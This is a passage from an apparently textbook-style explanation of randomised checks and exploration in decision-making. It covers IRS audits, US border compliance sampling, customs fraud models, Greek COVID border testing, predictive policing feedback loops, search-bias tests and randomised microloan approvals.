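P(audit | j, k) = P(audit | j) × P(k | audit, j) / P(k | j)

Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group and finds that 40% of those audited underreported by more than $4,000. If random audits show that 20% of the whole group underreported by that much, the audit rate among those underreporters is 3% × 40/20 = 6%. Elzayn and colleagues made this calculation for Black and non-Black EITC claimants. Black claimants underreported by more on average, but the IRS also audited them at a higher rate than non-Black claimants who had underreported by similar amounts.

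The researchers then used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to simulate other ways of selecting EITC claimants for audit. Black claimants faced more audits than others when the researchers selected the returns with the most overclaimed refundable credits, which can be paid even to people who owe no tax, but fewer when they selected the returns with the most underreported tax of any kind.

The largest amounts of underreported tax came from people who had substantial business income but reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the EITC. These people were disproportionately non-Black. Returns filed by Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children, which leads to large credit corrections. A rule that targets only credits misses much of the tax the first group owes.

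The IRS has said publicly that the model behind its main EITC audit programme targets overclaimed refundable credits. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that this policy choice explains much of the disparity among claimants. Better predictions of overclaimed credits would not remove that part of the disparity. They also found signs that the prediction model itself makes the disparity larger than differences in overclaiming would justify. Selecting claimants by total underreported tax would find more misreporting with the same number of EITC audits, but the IRS would have to examine more business income, which costs more per audit.

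These results come from simulations, and confidentiality rules limited what the researchers could publish about the IRS's real models. Research audits may also miss some misreporting, though the researchers expect this to matter less for EITC claimants than for people with very high incomes. Repeating the study with recent data would be harder because five years at the present sampling rate would include fewer than 2,500 EITC returns, compared with more than 12,500 in five years of the old research sample.

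## Police, customs and border searches

As in the apple tasting problem, a customs service does not learn whether the travellers its officers wave through are smuggling. To estimate how many smugglers the officers miss, the service has to search a random sample of those travellers.

### Random checks at the US border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) does this through a programme called COMPEX, short for Compliance Examination. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) explains the method. A computer picks a random sample of the private vehicles that officers have already cleared for entry, and officers then give each one a full secondary inspection. Any violation they find is one that the ordinary inspection missed. CBP multiplies the rate of major violations in the sample by the number of travellers it did not refer for secondary inspection, which gives an estimate of the violations it missed.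 It then calculates

interception rate = violations found / (violations found + estimated violations missed)

where "violations found" are those from ordinary inspections.

Suppose a million travellers enter in a year. Officers search 20,000 who look suspicious and find 240 violations, a hit rate of 1.2%. They also search a random 12,000 of the other 980,000 and find 12, a hit rate of 0.1%. At that rate, there are an estimated 980 violations among the 980,000, so the searches based on suspicion intercept 240 of 1,220 violations, or 20%. The estimate depends on only 12 cases, and changing that count by one standard error either way gives an interception rate between 16% and 26%.

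GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) examined the programme and reported similar real figures. The Customs Service, one of CBP's predecessors, sampled about 12,000 passengers a year at each large port. For fiscal 2000 it estimated that it caught 15.3% of serious violations at land borders and 20.4% at airports. It also estimated that targeted searches were 12.6 times as effective as random ones at land borders and 15.6 times as effective at airports. Officers were far better than chance at choosing whom to search, but they searched so few people that most violators got through.

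CBP also uses COMPEX to estimate the share of vehicles whose passengers obey all the rules, which was above 99% in every year from 2015 to 2018. This share is a poor measure of officers' performance, because in the example it would still be 99.9% even if they had caught nobody. The interception rate measures their work better, but the government treats recent values as sensitive and does not publish them. GAO found that CBP had set its target for this rate below the level it was already reaching.

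CBP also sends testers through its ports with false documents or hidden contraband, and ran 213 of these covert tests at land ports between fiscal 2013 and 2018. The tests can show how often officers catch a planted violation, but not how many real travellers are smuggling.

Random checks are easy to do badly. At the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, Customs left pedestrians and bus passengers, about a third of travellers, out of the sample. At Los Angeles airport, an inspector watching two lines of passengers told GAO that he always picked from the same one, so people in the other line had no chance of being selected. Inspectors at San Ysidro also examined one chosen vehicle only briefly, apparently without interviewing its occupants or running the required computer checks. Cursory random checks miss violations, which makes the estimated interception rate too high.

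The immigration service ran a similar programme, INTEX, on a much smaller scale and later ended it. The service checked one to five travellers a day at each port, and no port completed all its scheduled checks. At the example's rate of one violation per 1,000 travellers, five checks a day would find fewer than two violations a year.

### Exploration in customs fraud detection

Random checks can also improve targeting. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested this on import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Customs officers there had inspected nearly all imports, so the researchers knew which declarations were fraudulent and how much extra duty each inspection had raised.

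Researchers simulated a customs service that inspects only 10% of imports. The service starts with one month of data and retrains its fraud model every week on the inspections so far. One version always inspects the goods that the model rates most suspicious. The other uses 90% of its inspections on those goods and 10% on goods drawn at random from the rest. The last two columns show the extra duty collected, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

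| Country | Years | Declarations | Fraud rate | Model's picks only | 90% model, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2013–2016 | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 2013–2017 | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 2015–2019 | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

Exploration made little difference in M and N, but in T, where trade patterns changed quickly, the model failed without it. For one category of goods, the main source country changed in 2017. Without exploration, the model kept selecting familiar importers, and over five years it chose goods from only 1,392 of the country's 133,000 importers for inspection. About 62% of the goods it chose were not chosen by the exploring version, and only 5.9% of those were fraudulent, less than the average for all imports. Among the goods that only the exploring version's model chose, the fraud rate was 36.4%.

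One importer in T made 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017. Eight were fraudulent, and inspections had caught none of them. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud, and the updated model caught several later ones, including one worth $2,387 in extra duty. Kim and colleagues count 1,652 importers who similarly cheated from time to time and were inspected under the version with exploration, only 74 of whom the model reached without it.

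The researchers also tried using the exploratory inspections on varied goods about which the model was uncertain. This raised revenue by at most one percentage point over random picks. Random picks also have the advantage of a known selection probability. The service draws 1% of all imports from the 91% that the model does not select, so each random inspection represents 91 declarations. Weighting the results accordingly would give an unbiased estimate of fraud among the unselected goods.

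In *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) added a fourth country, C, and tested exploration shares from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps, using a simpler fraud model and random exploration. In C, the version without exploration did best until trade patterns began to change in 2018, after which a 20% share did best. In the last six months of data, the 20% version collected 37.7% of the possible revenue, compared with 28.8% without exploration. The best share was 10% in T and zero in M and N.

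A customs service can't know the best exploration share in advance, so Mai and colleagues designed a bandit to choose it from 21 options between 0 and 100%. The bandit favours shares that have recently led to more fraud being found, and considers only those within 25 points of a score that measures how much new declarations differ from those of the past four weeks. In T it collected 43.9% of possible revenue over the whole period, the same as the best fixed share. In M, where there was little change, it collected 56.2%, well below the 61.9% collected by a model that never explored.

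These results come from simulations on old records, from a time when importers expected nearly every declaration to be inspected. Importers who knew that only one in ten would be inspected might cheat more, and in new ways. That would probably make exploration more valuable than the simulations suggest, though the records can't show by how much.

### COVID tests at the Greek border

From 6 August to 1 November 2020, Greece used a bandit of this kind, called Eva, at all 40 of its points of entry to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues report the results in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021). In August and September, about 42,000 households a day submitted travel forms, and Greece could test about 17% of arriving households.

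Each household filled in the form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' ages and genders. The system worked in four steps:

1. Once a week, it sorted travellers into types. A statistical method called LASSO regression picked out the characteristics that recent test results showed to matter, such as a particular region within a country.
2. Every day, it estimated the infection rate for each type. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw rates jumped around. The researchers used empirical Bayes, which pulls each type's rate towards a typical rate, and pulls hardest on types with few tests.
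3. It gave each type a score that combined its estimated infection rate with the uncertainty of that estimate, and used the scores to divide up the tests available at each port.
4. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and the system updated its estimates.

To illustrate the second step, suppose one of 100 travellers from a region tests positive, a raw rate of 1%. If the method weights a typical rate of 0.2% as heavily as 500 tests, the estimate becomes (1 + 1)/(100 + 500), or 0.33%.

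The system set aside no fixed share of tests for exploration. It could test members of a type because the type was a known hot spot or because few of them had been tested lately, and the balance between these two reasons changed from day to day. The researchers feared that a greedy system would soon have no recent data on places with moderate infection rates and would miss a sudden outbreak there.

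Delayed results complicated the allocation of tests. If the system sends 200 tests to a type with little data and the results have not arrived by the next morning, the type still looks uncertain, and a simple bandit would send another 200. The researchers' algorithm instead updates its estimates as though the pending tests had already returned the expected number of positives, so the uncertainty falls at once. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that ports on remote islands also lacked reliable internet connections, so the system fixed each day's allocation in the morning.

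Greece had originally planned to test arrivals at random. Nobody ran that policy alongside Eva, so the researchers estimated its results from Eva's data by inverse probability weighting. If random testing would give each person at a port a probability p of being tested, and Eva tested travellers of a given type with probability π, then each infected traveller of that type found by Eva counts as p/π infected travellers found by random testing.

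Suppose 10,000 people arrive at a port that can test 2,000 of them. A hot spot accounts for 2,000 arrivals, of whom 20 are infected, and the other 8,000 arrivals also include 20 infected people. The system tests half of the first group and one in eight of the second, and finds 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 cases on average. Random testing would give everyone a 20% chance of being tested. To estimate how many cases it would find, the 10 cases from the hot spot count 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 each, and the other 2.5 count 0.2/0.125 = 1.6 each. The total is 8, which is 20% of the 40 infected people. The system therefore finds 12.5/8 = 1.56 times as many cases as random testing.

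The table gives the real estimates. It includes three other rules for testing people in proportion to public statistics on their country of origin, as the European Union had proposed.

| Policy compared with Eva | Infections found, August–September | Infections found, October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54% of Eva's total | 73% |
| In proportion to cases per head | 69% | 92% |
| In proportion to deaths per head | 73% | 89% |
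| In proportion to share of tests positive | 80% | 87% |

In the peak season, random testing would have found about 54% as many infected travellers as Greece's Eva system did, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Eva therefore found 1.85 times as many. Its advantage shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. The choice of whom to test matters less as the share tested approaches 100%.

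The comparison with random testing depends on overlap, meaning that some travellers of every type were tested each day. A type with no tests on a given day adds nothing to the estimate for random testing, even if some of its members were infected, so such gaps would overstate Eva's advantage. The comparisons also don't show how much of the benefit came from exploration. Eva may have done better than the rules based on public statistics only because it used fresh test results from actual travellers, which a greedy system would also have used.

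Those fresh results seem to have been valuable. Bastani and colleagues tried to predict from public statistics which countries had infection rates above 0.5% among arriving travellers. Their models had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, little or no better than guessing, and reached only 0.62 when they allowed for fixed differences between countries. Part of this failure may be due to errors in Eva's own estimates, which the models had to predict. The government used the estimates to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure. The researchers calculate that early decisions of this kind kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught.

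### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Police also find crime mainly where they look for it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a police force sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime and then adds the crimes they find to the records.

Their model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The balls represent crime records, and the share of each colour is the force's estimate of where crime happens.

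Suppose the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Early luck decides which neighbourhood looks more dangerous, and later data never correct it. If instead a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the officer ends up going to B practically every day. The force's records would then show nearly all the crime in B, when the true split between A and B is 10 to 11. A force that wanted only to find as many crimes as possible per patrol might still accept sending the officer to B.

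Crimes that residents report themselves don't depend on where the police go, so they weaken the feedback loop. The researchers used data on two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give the first neighbourhood 56.7% of them. It got 100% in the model when only police discoveries counted, and about 60% when discoveries and reports counted equally. The second figure is only slightly above the proportional share, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

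The correction is to discard discovered crimes from the data in proportion to how often police visit. If patrols go to neighbourhood A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the force discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. Suppose a patrol has a 50% chance of finding a crime in either place. Over 100 days, patrols visit A 90 times and find 45 crimes, and visit B 10 times and find 5. After the discards, each neighbourhood has 4.5 crimes on average, which correctly shows equal crime rates.

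Ensign and colleagues point out that discarding records in this way is a version of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which would instead count each crime in A as 1/0.9 and each crime in B as 1/0.1, giving 50 for each. Weighting would be less noisy because it uses all 50 records, while discarding keeps only 9. But a force can discard records before they go into commercial software, without changing the software. The researchers tested discarding on PredPol, which police departments were using. Over 300 simulated years in Oakland, PredPol's predictions swung widely and did not settle at the right split. With discarding, they varied around the right split but were still noisy.

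Both versions work in the simulations because the officer visits a neighbourhood chosen at random, with probability proportional to its predicted crime. They would not work for a force that always sends its patrols to the top-ranked neighbourhood. They also do not remove label bias. The researchers say their solution might fail if residents of one neighbourhood report a smaller share of crimes than those in the other.

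### Why average hit rates mislead

Researchers often check for bias in searches with the outcome test, which compares the share of searches of each group that find contraband, known as the hit rate. The idea is that officers who need less suspicion to search one group will search more innocent people from it, so their hit rate for that group will be lower.

The test should compare borderline drivers, because a lower threshold only adds searches of people near the threshold. The average hit rate also includes drivers far above it, whom any officer would search. This is the inframarginality problem. Suppose the police stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups, X and Y, with these chances of carrying contraband:

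| Chance of carrying contraband | Drivers in X | Drivers in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 800 |
| 4% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 80 | 40 |
| 40% | 20 | 60 |

If officers search every driver whose risk of carrying contraband is 10% or more, they treat groups X and Y alike. They search 100 drivers from each group and find contraband on 16 from X and 28 from Y. An outcome test based on these averages would wrongly indicate that officers are biased against X.

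Now suppose officers search drivers from Y whose chance of carrying contraband is as low as 4%, compared with 10% for X. They search 200 drivers from Y and find contraband on 32. The hit rate is 16% for both groups, so the test detects no bias, although officers search Y twice as often and at a lower threshold. Dropping the extra 100 searches of Y would lose only 4 of the 48 finds across both groups.

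Officers could use a lottery to measure those marginal hit rates. An officer who was nearly undecided about a driver would record this, and a device would then choose "search" or "release" with equal odds. The drivers searched this way are a random sample of the borderline cases in their group. With 300 such searches in each group, officers would find contraband on about 30 drivers from X and 12 from Y. The difference of 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2, would be enough to show that the thresholds differ. Without the lottery, officers would search the borderline drivers they had a hunch about, and the sample would again be selective.

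*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* avoids the problem by assuming that drivers respond to the police. In its model, officers who want to find as many drugs as possible search more often wherever they find more, and drivers who expect more searches carry less. This continues until searches of every kind of driver succeed equally often, so average and marginal hit rates are the same. The paper applies the resulting test to Maryland data and finds the racial gap in search rates consistent with unprejudiced officers. This conclusion depends on drivers knowing their chances of being searched and adjusting to them. The drivers in the table above don't adjust, and the same test would show no prejudice in the officers who use a lower threshold for Y.

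### Evidence from differences between troopers

Without randomised searches, researchers can try to estimate marginal hit rates by comparing officers who search at different rates. *Racial Profiling Without Efficiency Gains* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2020) tests whether police face a trade-off between equal treatment and finding contraband. If officers search the most suspicious drivers first, each extra search should be less likely to find contraband, and officers who search more should have lower hit rates.

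The calculation works as it did for the two loan officers. Suppose one trooper searches 20 of 1,000 drivers and finds contraband on 6, and another searches 60 of 1,000 similar drivers and finds it on 18. The second trooper's extra 40 searches had a hit rate of 12/40, or 30%, the same as each trooper's overall rate. If the second trooper had found contraband on only 10 drivers, the extra searches would have had a hit rate of 4/40, or 10%.

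The Texas data look like the first case. The published version of Feigenberg and Miller's *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?* uses differences in search rates between highway patrol troopers and within each trooper's record. Feigenberg and Miller find that search rates are unrelated to the share of searches that find contraband. Troopers searched black and Hispanic motorists more than twice as often as white motorists, and those searches were no more likely to find contraband. Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers could search all groups at the same rate, keep the total number of searches the same, and find more contraband. They suggest that troopers have limited ability to tell which motorists are carrying it.

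As with the loan officers, differences in skill can distort the comparison. If the troopers who search most are also the best at spotting contraband, their skill could hide a real fall in the value of extra searches. Comparisons within one trooper's record reduce this problem because they hold much of the trooper's skill constant, and a lottery would remove it.

Feigenberg and Miller later found a similar pattern for income in *Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches* (2024). Police in their data searched low-income motorists more often, but those searches found contraband less often. To separate the effect of looking poor from everything else about a driver, they compared stops of the same person in different vehicles. Troopers were more likely to search the same person when the car suggested a low income. The researchers estimate that police would find more contraband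 by ignoring this signal. The researchers also offer some evidence that arrests of low-income motorists cause officers less trouble, which might explain why officers prefer to search them.

Police rarely randomise searches to estimate anything, partly because the law often requires grounds for suspicion. COMPEX is the closest real example, and it is possible because border officers may inspect anyone who enters the country. On the road, a lottery could include only drivers whom officers already had legal grounds to search. It would measure the hit rate among the least suspicious of those drivers, but not how many people who don't meet the legal standard for a search carry contraband.

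## Loans granted at random

Lenders can randomise more easily than police forces because applicants want the loan that a lottery might give them. Lenders in South Africa, the Philippines, Nigeria, Kenya and Bosnia have approved some doubtful applicants at random, and economists have studied how well these borrowers repaid and how the loans affected them.

| Country | Years | Typical loan | Length | Annual interest rate |
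|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2004 | $127 | 4 months | 200% |
| Philippines | 2006–2007 | $220 | 13 weeks | over 60% |
| Nigeria | 2019–2020 | $15 (first loan) | 28 days | 195–287% |
| Kenya | 2018–2022 | $36 | 27 days | about 200% |
| Bosnia | 2008–2009 | $1,012 | 57 weeks | 22% |

Most of these loans cost borrowers far more than those in the example, where the lender earns 15 on each repaid loan of 100 and needs 87% of its borrowers to repay to break even. The South African lender collected 1,470 rand on a repaid loan of 1,000, so before running costs it could break even with only 68% repaying, even if defaulters paid nothing.

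### South Africa: a second look at refused applicants

For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with one of South Africa's largest microlenders, whose senior managers suspected that branch staff were rejecting too many applicants. Over two months, loan officers at eight branches assessed more than 3,000 first-time applicants. They approved about 1,700 and sorted the rest into 787 "marginal" rejects and 705 "egregious" ones, who had extremely poor credit histories, too much debt or signs of fraud. The officers then received software instructions to approve a random subset of the marginal applicants, with a 50% chance for those with better credit scores and a 25% chance for the others.

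The software picked 325 people for loans, but only 172 of them (53%) got one. Branch managers had the final say, and part of their pay depended on how well loans performed. They also lent to 7 of the 462 people the software had rejected.

Of the 172 marginal borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 borrowers whom staff had approved normally. After staff costs, the lender made about 201 rand ($32) on each marginal loan and 284 rand on each normal one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the gap comes from loan size, which averaged 1,021 rand for marginal borrowers and 1,259 rand for the others. Before staff costs, the lender earned 26% on its marginal loans and 27% on its normal ones. Its managers considered the marginal loans well worth making, but the company merged into a bank holding company in 2005, before they could act on the results.

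The 71.5% is the repayment rate among refused applicants whom staff will accept after a prompt. A lender that wants to encourage its staff to be more lenient needs that figure. But the repayment rate among all 325 people could be anywhere from 38%, if everyone the managers turned down would have defaulted, to 85%, if they would all have repaid. The data don't cover the 705 egregious rejects, who made up about 22% of applicants and had no chance of a loan.

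Six to twelve months later, a survey firm interviewed 626 of the 787 households. Karlan and Zinman compared everyone assigned to approval with everyone assigned to refusal, whether or not they got a loan. People assigned to approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Everyone had a confirmed job when they applied, so the loans probably helped people keep their jobs, for instance by paying for transport. People assigned to approval scored 0.15 standard deviations worse on an index of stress and depression, but 0.07 better on an index of all the outcomes combined. About half of those assigned to approval got loans, so the effect of an actual loan would be roughly twice as large as these differences.

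### The Philippines: odds set by a credit score

At First Macro Bank near Manila, applicants' credit scores determined their chance of approval, which was 60% or 85% for those in the middle range. Of the 2,158 applicants who met the bank's basic requirements, 166 scored too low to have any chance. The bank could therefore estimate default rates for the kinds of people who made up the other 92%, apart from those who withdrew.

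Branch staff did not see the scores or know that the decisions were partly random. Even so, an account officer at one branch opened the software's files and changed both the random assignments and the applicants' data. The researchers discovered this through audits that checked the proportion of applicants assigned to approval and compared the computer records with the handwritten forms. They dropped that branch.

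Borrowers were late at some point on a third of the loans, and the bank wrote off 7.4%. Karlan and Zinman surveyed 1,113 of the 1,601 applicants in the lottery after 11 to 22 months. Those assigned to approval had 0.27 (31%) fewer paid employees and slightly fewer businesses. Their well-being was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a marginally significant difference. But they were 10 percentage points more likely to say that family or friends could lend them 10,000 pesos (about $220) in an emergency. They were also less likely to hold insurance other than health insurance. Karlan and Zinman conclude that the loans helped households cope with risk but did not help their businesses grow.

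### Nigeria: approval whatever the score

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a company that lends through a smartphone app and scores applicants using data from their phones. The company entered a random 8% of its new applicants, 46,937 people, into the trial. It approved half of them whatever their score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual cut-off to the rest.

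This design has the widest coverage of the five. People at every score had an even chance of automatic approval, so the company's records can show how the default rate changes across the full range of scores. The records show this only for people who accept a loan, about 85% of those approved.

The researchers texted everyone in the trial an invitation to a phone survey, and analysed the answers of 1,618 people about three months after they signed up. In this group, 7% of loans ended in default, and 23% of borrowers defaulted. Since a defaulter can't borrow again, these figures imply a little over three loans per borrower.

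Among people below the usual cut-off, automatic approval raised the share who took any loan by 37 percentage points and increased borrowing from the company by about $30. It improved subjective well-being, measured by an index of life satisfaction and depression symptoms, by 0.28 standard deviations. It had no clear effect on income, spending or savings. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reports the same pattern.

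The effect on well-being is surprisingly large. The researchers cite a review in which cash transfers worth about eleven times as much improved mental health by only 0.1 standard deviations. They suggest that a small sum helps most when it arrives at the moment of need. The survey may have exaggerated the benefit. The 1,618 respondents were 3.4% of the people in the trial, and the researchers weighted their answers only for differences between the two groups and between sign-up weeks. If unhappy borrowers ignored the text message more often than unhappy refused applicants did, the estimate is too high. Borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the money, so some of the cost was still to come.

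### Kenya: the missing defaulters

In April 2018 a digital lender in Kenya began approving a very small random share of the applications that its scoring model had rejected. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) analysed the results in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, which *The Accounting Review* published in 2025. The newspaper article *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income* (2025) names the lender as Tala.

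The lender has a repayment record for every random loan, so as long as it knows the lottery's odds, it can estimate how rejected applicants would repay. Tala's 5% default rate covers its whole portfolio, and the rate among randomly approved borrowers is likely to be higher.

The study mainly examines how the loans affected borrowers. Approved borrowers reported 21% higher monthly income than similar people who had been refused, and were more likely to be working. They also received text messages about larger payments and travelled to more cities, which the researchers treat as signs of financial well-being.

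Tala recorded income and employment only when someone applied for a loan, so the main analysis includes only people who applied again. Defaulters could not reapply until they had repaid. The main sample therefore excludes the borrowers most likely to have suffered from their loans.

Suppose a loan has no effect on anyone's job, and 20% of people lose their jobs anyway. Borrowers who lose their jobs default and disappear from the data, while refused applicants who lose theirs still need money, so they apply again and stay in it. Everyone left in the approved group has a job, compared with 80% of the refused group, so the loans would seem to raise employment by 20 percentage points. Chen and colleagues matched the two groups on credit score and application dates, but that can't correct for who drops out of the data after the first application.

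The researchers also analysed 10,155 matched pairs using data that the app collected every month, whether or not a person applied again. They still found larger payments and more travel, over an average of 235 days. The monthly data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people who deleted the app dropped out of the data, and defaulters had good reason to delete it. It also didn't include income or employment.

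The lender designed and ran the experiment alone, then gave the researchers the data. It has an interest in the findings, which Tala (2025) said made it "more confident than ever" in its market position.

### What a lottery tells the lender

The South African results suggest that the lender's rules were too strict, at least for people whom staff would accept after a prompt. The Nigerian results are less encouraging for a lender that cares only about profit. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) used the survey sample to predict the profit from each customer (the amount repaid minus the amount borrowed). Predicted profit rose with the credit score and was clearly negative at the lowest scores.

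The predicted gains in well-being were largest for customers at the bottom, on whom the company lost money. The paper calculates that the company could raise average welfare by 11% if it gave up 0.1% of its profit. The 11% figure is hard to interpret, because the average predicted effect on welfare under the most profitable policy was negative. But a lender with a social purpose could use the predictions to identify the unprofitable customers who would benefit most.

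According to the newspaper article, the Kenyan study challenges old assumptions about credit risk in emerging markets. But a lender can't tell from the benefits to borrowers alone whether its cut-off is too strict, because it also needs to know how many of them default.

Default rates often rise only slightly just below the cut-off. In South Africa, marginal borrowers were 4.9 percentage points less likely to repay in full. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), which studies American borrowers whose loans were not assigned by lottery, estimates that those who were barely approved default 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group. Neither figure applies to people far below the cut-off.

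Finding the best cut-off takes many more loans than estimating an average. Suppose the lender in the example divides group B by score into three bands of 1,000 people, who default at 11%, 20% and 29%. The first band is worth lending to, since each loan would earn 2.35 on average. But a 10% lottery makes only about 100 loans in that band, so the standard error is 3.1 points, and the lender can't tell whether the band's default rate is above or below the break-even rate of 13%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take nearly 1,000 loans, or almost everyone in the band. Loans near the break-even point lose little on average, so the lender can offer high odds just below its cut-off and much lower odds further down, as Stripe does.

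Lottery data can also change which features a retrained model relies on. Among the borrowers whom South African staff approved normally, 78% of those with high credit scores repaid in full, compared with 69% of those with low scores. Among the marginal borrowers, the figures were 68% and 75%. With only 172 loans, this reversal could be chance, but it would also make sense if officers had refused high-scoring applicants for other reasons, such as doubts about their employment. A model trained only on normal approvals would then give a high score too much weight when assessing people whom officers had refused.

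A lender also needs random loans to check whether retraining has worked. The comparison of reject inference methods used Monedo's 1,967 random loans for this check.

### One large experiment or several small ones

A lender can also learn by varying the size of loans. *Optimal Information Acquisition Strategies* (Mendelson and Zhu, 2024) models a lender that makes a series of loans to one borrower and doesn't know how much that person can repay. If the repayment due is more than the borrower's income for the period, the borrower defaults and the relationship ends. Each repaid loan shows that the income is at least the amount repaid.

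If the market fixes the interest rate, the best strategy is a long series of small experiments. The lender increases the loan a little after each repayment, by smaller and smaller amounts, and the repayments approach a limit x̄ that satisfies

x̄ f(x̄) / (1 − F(x̄)) = 1 − (1 − ρ)d / ((1 − d)ρ)

Here F is the distribution of borrowers' incomes and f is its density, d is 1/(1 + r) for an interest rate r, and ρ is the value today of one unit of money next period. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the monthly interest rate is 15% and ρ is 0.99, the limit is about 48.

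Each increase in the repayment trades possible extra interest against the risk of default. If a borrower has already repaid 40, raising the repayment to 41 carries a 1 in 60 chance of default. The possible extra interest outweighs this risk, so the increase is worth about 3 to the lender. If the borrower has already repaid 60, raising the repayment to 61 carries a 1 in 40 chance of default and costs the lender about 8 on average, because a default would lose it a larger stream of future interest.

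The best strategy can change when the lender also sets the interest rate. If demand elasticity, which measures how strongly borrowing responds to the rate, is constant or increasing, the best strategy is one large experiment. The lender makes a single test loan and keeps offering the same amount at the same rate for as long as the borrower repays.

This model concerns the size of loans to one person whose income never changes, but a lender faces a similar choice when deciding how many refused applicants to approve. Suppose the lender in the example plans 300 lottery loans to group B, at an expected cost of 2,400. It could instead make 100 loans first, and make the other 200 only if fewer than 17 borrowers default. If the true default rate were 20%, there would be an 81% chance of stopping after the first 100, and the expected cost would fall to about 1,100. If the true rate were 10%, the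 chance of stopping by mistake would be only 2%.

Smaller batches take longer because the lender has to wait for each one to finish before starting the next. With one-year loans, three batches of 100 would take three years. A digital lender with one-month loans could complete them in a few months. Stopping early also biases the simple average, as it does with bandit data.

### Why default rates change

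A lottery measures the default rate on one loan product, in one period, under one set of debt collection rules. The rate may differ if any of these changes.

Repayment of a first loan is weak evidence that a borrower will repay a larger one. In Nigeria and Kenya, borrowers who repaid could get bigger loans. A customer who repays loans of $10, $15 and $20 with 15% interest and then defaults on $30 has repaid three loans out of four, but the lender has earned $6.75 in interest and lost $30. The prospect of bigger loans also gives people a reason to repay the first one, so they might repay less often if the lender offered only a single loan. The Nigerian company randomised the largest first loan it would offer, between about $3 and $36. A lender can use this design to measure directly how default changes with loan size.

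The lender also has to decide when to count a loan as a default. Tala waits until a year after the due date. Karlan and Zinman's South African data ended in May 2005, when most of the unpaid loans were at least 90 days late, and they assumed the lender would collect nothing more.

Collection methods also affect repayment. *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, by Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, describes a trial with borrowers who were 90 to 150 days late in repaying a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa. Among those who received ordinary reminders, 16% paid something, compared with 25% of those offered the option of splitting the debt into four weekly instalments. The borrowers in both groups were alike, so the change in terms explains the difference.

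Economic conditions can also shift during an experiment. In April 2020, halfway through the Kenyan lottery, Tala stopped reporting defaulters to credit bureaus because of a central bank order during the pandemic. This removed one reason for borrowers to repay.

The Bosnian experiment took place during the financial crisis. For *The Impacts of Microcredit*, Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues (2012) asked loan officers to identify applicants they would normally refuse but might accept if they could take a little more risk. The officers left out people with bad credit histories, too much debt or signs of fraud. Unlike the South African applicants, the 1,196 people in the lottery knew they had a 50% chance of a loan. Almost everyone offered a loan took it.

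These borrowers defaulted much more often than the lender's regular clients in the same period, and the lender lost an average of $268 on each. The experiment can't show how they would have repaid in a normal year. The lottery still reached some good customers, since 24% of the marginal borrowers went on to receive another loan, compared with 16% of regular first-time clients.

### Did the borrowers gain?

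A loan's effect on a borrower depends on what they would have done without it. In the Philippines, refused applicants could still try other lenders, though few probably succeeded, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Microcredit in the Philippines*. In South Africa, people assigned to approval were not significantly more likely to have taken a loan from any source, but they had 28% more loans on average. They borrowed more from microlenders and less from banks, shops and other formal lenders. In Nigeria, people who got automatic approval borrowed less from friends and family. These experiments therefore measure the effect of approval by one more lender, which may be smaller than the effect of having credit at all.

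The best evidence of benefit comes from South Africa. The survey took place after the first loans were due, 80% of households responded, and the comparison included borrowers who had defaulted. Two years later, people assigned to approval were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower on average. This is some evidence against a debt trap, although some people had scores only because of the loans, so the people with scores in the two groups were not quite alike.

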